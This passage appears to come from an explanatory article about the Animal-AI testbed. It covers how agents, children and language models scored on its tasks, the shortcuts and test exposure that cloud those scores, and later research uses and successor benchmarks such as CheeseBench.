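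Crosby and colleagues watched the agents and found a simpler cause. Many of them did not react to food in the upper half of their view. They had presumably trained mostly with food on the ground, which appears lower in the image, and had never learned to connect a green patch higher up with reward. An agent that ignores the food fails regardless of what it has learned about gravity. The baseline did not have this problem because its programmer had told it to steer towards food colours anywhere in the image, so its score of 40.7% is not evidence that it understood gravity either.

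An experimenter could check for this by adding a control task that places food high in the agent's view but requires no reasoning about falling or support. If the agent ignores that food too, its gravity score should not count.

### After the tests became public

After the competition, the team published all 900 configurations, and anyone could play them in a browser and watch the entrants' solutions. Crosby and colleagues acknowledged that the tests were no longer secret and wrote that they were adding a new hidden set, with unseen variations, to measure progress and avoid some of the overfitting that would follow.

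That set does not seem to have appeared. Ecosyste.ms' catalogue copy of the notes for the next major version, *Animal-AI 3* (2021), lists the 900 competition tasks among the contents. Its version history, up to 3.0.1, records new objects, controls and graphics but no hidden tests. Voudouris and colleagues describe the original tasks as "(initially) held-out" and use the same public Testbed to evaluate newer agents, including two they had trained on part of it.

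The 2019 competition scores come from hidden tests. Whether the tests are hidden from a later agent depends on what its developer trained it on, so before the tests were public, Beyret and colleagues asked everyone using them to disclose their training set-up. Researchers who want a hidden test today can write new configurations and keep them from the developer until the agent is finished.

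## What later studies found and who has used the environment

Beyret and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people would score close to 100% on the tests. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, called this an untested assumption and were the first to check it. Simple-looking tasks can be harder than adults expect. Children, for example, do not reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are eight to ten.

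### Children against the 2019 agents

The researchers picked four tasks at random from each of the Testbed's ten levels and turned them into a browser game. Children watched a two-minute video, practised in tutorial arenas, and played at home with the arrow keys. Of the 59 who finished all 40 tasks, the researchers dropped those who had failed too many of the first four, leaving 52 children aged 6 to 10. The same rule and some missing data reduced the 61 competition agents to 30, so the comparison left out the weakest agents.

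The main measure was accuracy, the share of a task's maximum points that a player collected. The children averaged 0.61 and the agents 0.34. For each level, the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent outscored a randomly chosen child, with ties counted as half. A value of 50% means the two groups were evenly matched.

| Level | Chance that the agent outscored the child |
|---|---|
| 1. Fetching food | 35% |
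| 2. Choosing the better reward | 43% |
| 3. Obstacles | 3% |
| 4. Avoiding harm | 17% |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | 13% |
| 6. Generalisation | 10% |
| 7. Internal models | 19% |
| 8. Object permanence | 5% |
| 9. Numerosity | 14% |
| 10. Causal reasoning | 25% |

The difference between the children and the agents was statistically significant on every level except the first two. It was smaller on level 10 than on level 3, mainly because the children also did badly on level 10.

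At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so none is impossible for a person. But the children's average accuracy was below the average pass mark, which is hard to reconcile with a human score near 100%. The researchers didn't test adults, who might do much better.

The controls probably caused some of the children's failures. On average, the children did poorly on the two hook tasks, although human infants can solve a real string-pulling task at about 42 weeks. Players can only push, so a child has to drag the food out by reversing into the block or by turning away from the food and pushing. The block is also too large to see all at once.

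Experience with video games also mattered. The children's scores fell into two loose groups, and those who often played games with a joystick were more likely to be in one of them. Age made no significant difference in the main analysis. (The paper's table of scores by age has identical rows for six- and eight-year-olds, which looks like a copying error.)

Some conditions favoured the children. They had twice as long as the agents for each task, could learn from one task to the next, and might have had help from a parent. But the agents received their speed as numbers, while the children had to read it off a display. This may be why the two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, beat the average child on some tasks where the lights went out. Overall, both agents scored at the 22nd percentile of the children.

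The study also found signs that the agents relied on shortcuts. Level 6 repeats earlier kinds of task with irrelevant details changed, such as the colour of the walls and floor. Voudouris and colleagues found that the 30 agents scored very differently on a plain food-fetching task and a similar one in odd colours. The colour of the floor should not affect an agent that has learned to go to any food it sees. However, this evidence comes from one pair of tasks, and Trrrrr did well on the recoloured one.

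A second piece of evidence for shortcuts is weaker. Two tasks on level 6 have the same fence-shaped barrier and differ only in where the agent and the food start. The researchers compared each with a similar task on level 3. One difference was significant (p = 0.031) and the other narrowly was not (p = 0.054). They inferred that the starting positions had affected the agents, but the two results are nearly the same, and they report no direct test of one fence task against the other.

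The delayed-gratification tasks are more informative. Ironbar succeeded on one but did poorly on another, in which the lights also went out, while Trrrrr did the reverse. An agent with a general ability to wait for a better reward should have done reasonably well on both.

### Newer algorithms, trained on the tests themselves

The agents in the 2022 study had never seen the tests. In 2025, Voudouris and colleagues instead trained two agents on the Testbed itself, one with PPO and the other with Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns to predict what will happen next and uses the predictions to choose its actions. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) calls such a predictor a world model.

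Each agent trained for 25 million steps on one variant of every task, starting with level 1 and adding a level at a time. The researchers then tested it on all 900 configurations. It had trained on a third of them, and the rest were close variants.

Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th of 64 in the 2019 competition, and a simple hand-coded agent 27th. PPO would have come 61st, one place behind an agent that moved at random. Both learning agents, Dreamer-v3 and PPO, would have finished far behind Trrrrr and ironbar.

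The agents had practised on these same tasks, so poor generalisation cannot be the whole explanation. But they had little practice on the hardest ones. Level 10 was in the curriculum for only the last 7 million steps, spread over 300 configurations, which gives about 47 attempts at each if episodes averaged 500 steps.

Trrrrr and ironbar also used PPO, and ironbar trained for fewer steps, so the choice of algorithm doesn't explain the result either. But the developers of those two agents had customised both the algorithm and the training arenas, while the 2025 agents worked through the test tasks in order. Voudouris and colleagues expected more training and a better curriculum to raise the scores.

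A smaller experiment in the same paper directly tested the effect of a curriculum. It recreated the operant chamber, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The agent had to find a button, press it from the front, and then collect the food that appeared beside it. An untrained agent that starts far from the button rarely presses it by accident, so it has little to learn from.

The researchers trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 for 2 million steps each, with and without a curriculum. The curriculum first placed the agent right in front of the button, which it was likely to bump into, and then moved the starting point further away in stages. This resembles shaping, in which animal trainers reward each step towards the behaviour they want.

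Dreamer-v3 learned the task with and without the curriculum, but did significantly better with it. PPO never learned to press the button without the curriculum. With it, PPO solved the task from some starting positions, but its scores over 100 test episodes were not significantly better than the random agent's. PPO had done well on an easier task, collecting fruit that fell from a tree, where it performed nearly as well as a hand-coded agent.

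These results appear to come from one trained agent per condition. The 100 episodes measure how good that agent was, but a second training run might have produced a better or worse one.

### Language models at the controls

In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 40 tasks that the children had played, three times each. None of the models had been trained in the arena.

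A written prompt explained the objects and the goal. The model then received an image of the arena and replied with a short script written with three commands: `Think` to reason in words, `Go` to move a number of units, and `Turn` to rotate by a number of degrees. After the script ran, the model received one new image. It could send at most 30 scripts per episode.

All three models completed some tasks on levels 1 and 2 and had occasional successes on levels 5, 6 and 8. None of them passed any level more often than the ten best competition agents did on average, and the children did better on every level. In a second experiment, the researchers added a worked example with pictures to the prompt and repeated the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse on both, and Claude got slightly worse on level 1 and better on level 2. With 12 attempts per level, one extra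 pass raises the score by about 8 percentage points, so these changes are weak evidence that the example had any effect.

The controls partly explain the low scores. A model that turned 180 degrees received no observations during the turn, so it could miss food to its side. Mecattaf and colleagues also saw models aim slightly off, narrowly miss the food and have to come back.

The prompt made such misses more likely because it forbade turns of less than 25 degrees, although the agent can turn by 6. Suppose food lies 20 units away and 15 degrees to the right. The software rounds a 25-degree turn down to 24, so a model that makes the smallest permitted turn and drives forward will pass about 3 units from the centre of the food. It could turn more precisely by combining a right turn with a left one, but that would use two of its 30 scripts.

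Searches in December 2026 found no published test of a 2025 or 2026 language model in Animal-AI. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose model, succeeded on 87.3% of the tasks in a simulated robot-hand benchmark and 81.9% in a tabletop one. It had demonstrations to study beforehand and up to ten times the usual number of steps. The 2024 scores are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform in the arena.

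### What researchers have used it for

Some researchers use Animal-AI to test new designs for learning agents. Mitchener, Tuckey, Crosby and Russo published one in 2022 called Detect, Understand, Act. As *Recent Trends in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2023) describes it, the first part turns the camera image into symbols that stand for what is in view. The second part learns logical rules and applies them to those symbols to decide what to do next. The third part is a set of small PPO agents, each trained beforehand, and the rules select which one steers. A person can read the rules, whereas a single network that goes straight from pixels to actions is much harder to interpret.

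Other researchers use the environment to improve how abilities are measured. An agent can fail a test for several reasons, so Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, describe each test by its demands, such as how far away the food is and whether it goes out of sight. They use formulas to link the agent's chance of success to these demands and to its abilities. They then estimate several abilities at once from the agent's whole pattern of passes and failures.

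As a simplified example, suppose an agent fails to find food that has rolled behind a wall, and it seems equally likely that it steers badly or that it lacks object permanence. The experimenter then leaves the food in view beside the same wall. Say an agent that steers badly would pass this second test 20% of the time, and one that steers well but lacks object permanence would pass 90% of the time. If the agent passes, the probability that it lacks object permanence rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. An average over the two tests would hide this, because one pass out of two doesn't show which test the agent passed.

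Inferences like this need many tests that vary one demand at a time, and the Testbed has only 90 configurations for object permanence. In July 2022, according to Animal-AI's timeline, a group led by Voudouris presented a much larger set at a workshop in Vienna. It contains over 12,000 tasks. In one, food drops behind a wall while the agent is frozen in place, and the agent then has to find it. With so many versions, an experimenter can check whether success depends on the colour of the wall or the side on which the food disappears. A later set by Rutar and colleagues has over 5,000 tasks on what objects can be used for.

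Researchers also use the arena to model how animals learn. Lind and Vinken (2021) asked whether associative learning, in which an animal links stimuli and actions to the rewards that follow, could explain intelligent behaviour in animals generally. They trained and tested their agents on a variation of the Testbed. This reverses the usual purpose of the tests, because if a purely associative learner passes one, that is evidence that the task requires nothing more sophisticated. Cardoso and colleagues (2023) studied what should count as a stimulus in a model of associative learning.

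Most of this work comes from the group that built the environment. Apart from the 2020 paper on the Testbed, Voudouris and colleagues list 12 studies that used the environment or introduced new tasks for it. Ten of them share at least one author with the 2019 paper, usually Cheke, Crosby or Hernández-Orallo. The exceptions are Lind and Vinken's study and a 2024 paper by Freire, Amil and Verschure on agents that remember sequences of events. In 2021, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo won three years of funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, to build better evaluation tools with Animal-AI.

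The list may miss some outside work, and it leaves out the roughly 60 teams in the competition, most of which had no part in building the software. Still, the environment has been much more successful as a research tool for one group than as a shared standard.

### Environments that came after

*Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) replaced the rolling ball with a soft-bodied, four-legged creature, and the agent has to control all eight of its joints to walk. The new environment keeps the Testbed's ten categories and adds two: an easier starting level, in which the agent learns to reach food right in front of it, and a test of whether it can cross rough ground.

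In a later set of tests, the user picks a level and a difficulty from 0 to 10, and the software generates a random arena. Users can reproduce the same arena with a number called a seed, and the developers have reserved some seeds for future evaluations. The original environment's configuration files have allowed random positions and rotations since 2019, although the developers of the later tests criticise it for requiring users to set these by hand.

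The software also includes a curriculum that determines which tasks the agent practises next. For each combination of level and difficulty, it takes the last ten rewards and divides their spread σ by the absolute value of their average μ to get z = σ/|μ|. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. The higher the z, the more often the agent gets that combination. For example, a task with an average reward of 1 and a spread of 0.1 has a z of 0.1, while a task with an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5 has a z of 1, so the agent will practise the second task more. The rule has a weakness when the average is close to zero. An average of 0.01 with a spread of 0.1 gives a z of 10, although the agent's results are no more variable than on the first task.

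Beyret and colleagues avoided limbs so that poor motor control would not be mistaken for poor reasoning. Legs make that mistake possible again, because an agent that fails to fetch hidden food may simply not have learned to walk. They also let researchers study how an agent coordinates its body, which is not possible with a ball-shaped agent. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz report no scores for trained agents.

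*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) removes almost all of the physical world by turning nine published rodent experiments into grids of text characters for language models to navigate. The models can step forward, turn left or right, or stay put. Every task comes with the same general prompt, which does not reveal the goal, so a model has to discover it from the rewards. Bugaud criticizes Animal-AI because its tasks do not follow specific rodent protocols, which makes it hard to compare an agent's score with an animal's.

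Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 13 models, succeeded on 86.7% of trials on average, compared with an estimated 78.9% for rodents and 38.0% for random moves. One of the nine tasks is a version of the eight-arm radial maze with food in four arms. Opus 4.7 solved it every time, while none of the smaller open-weight models got above 10%. Most of the leading models succeeded in only 10–40% of trials in the shuttle box, where the animal has to move to another compartment when a warning signal comes on.

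The comparison with rodents is rough. Bugaud estimated the animal figures from published learning curves, which often measured something other than success, such as route length. The models' scores are also biased upward, because each model played every task in three text formats and only the best of the three counted. The leading models usually had ten trials in each format. Under this rule, a model with a 50% chance of success on each trial would then score about 63% on average. With the map view alone, scores were roughly 5 to 15 points lower, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, a range that includes the rodent estimate. The map also gives the models information that the animals never had. In the water maze, a rodent must find a platform hidden below the surface, but the text grid marks the platform with a symbol.
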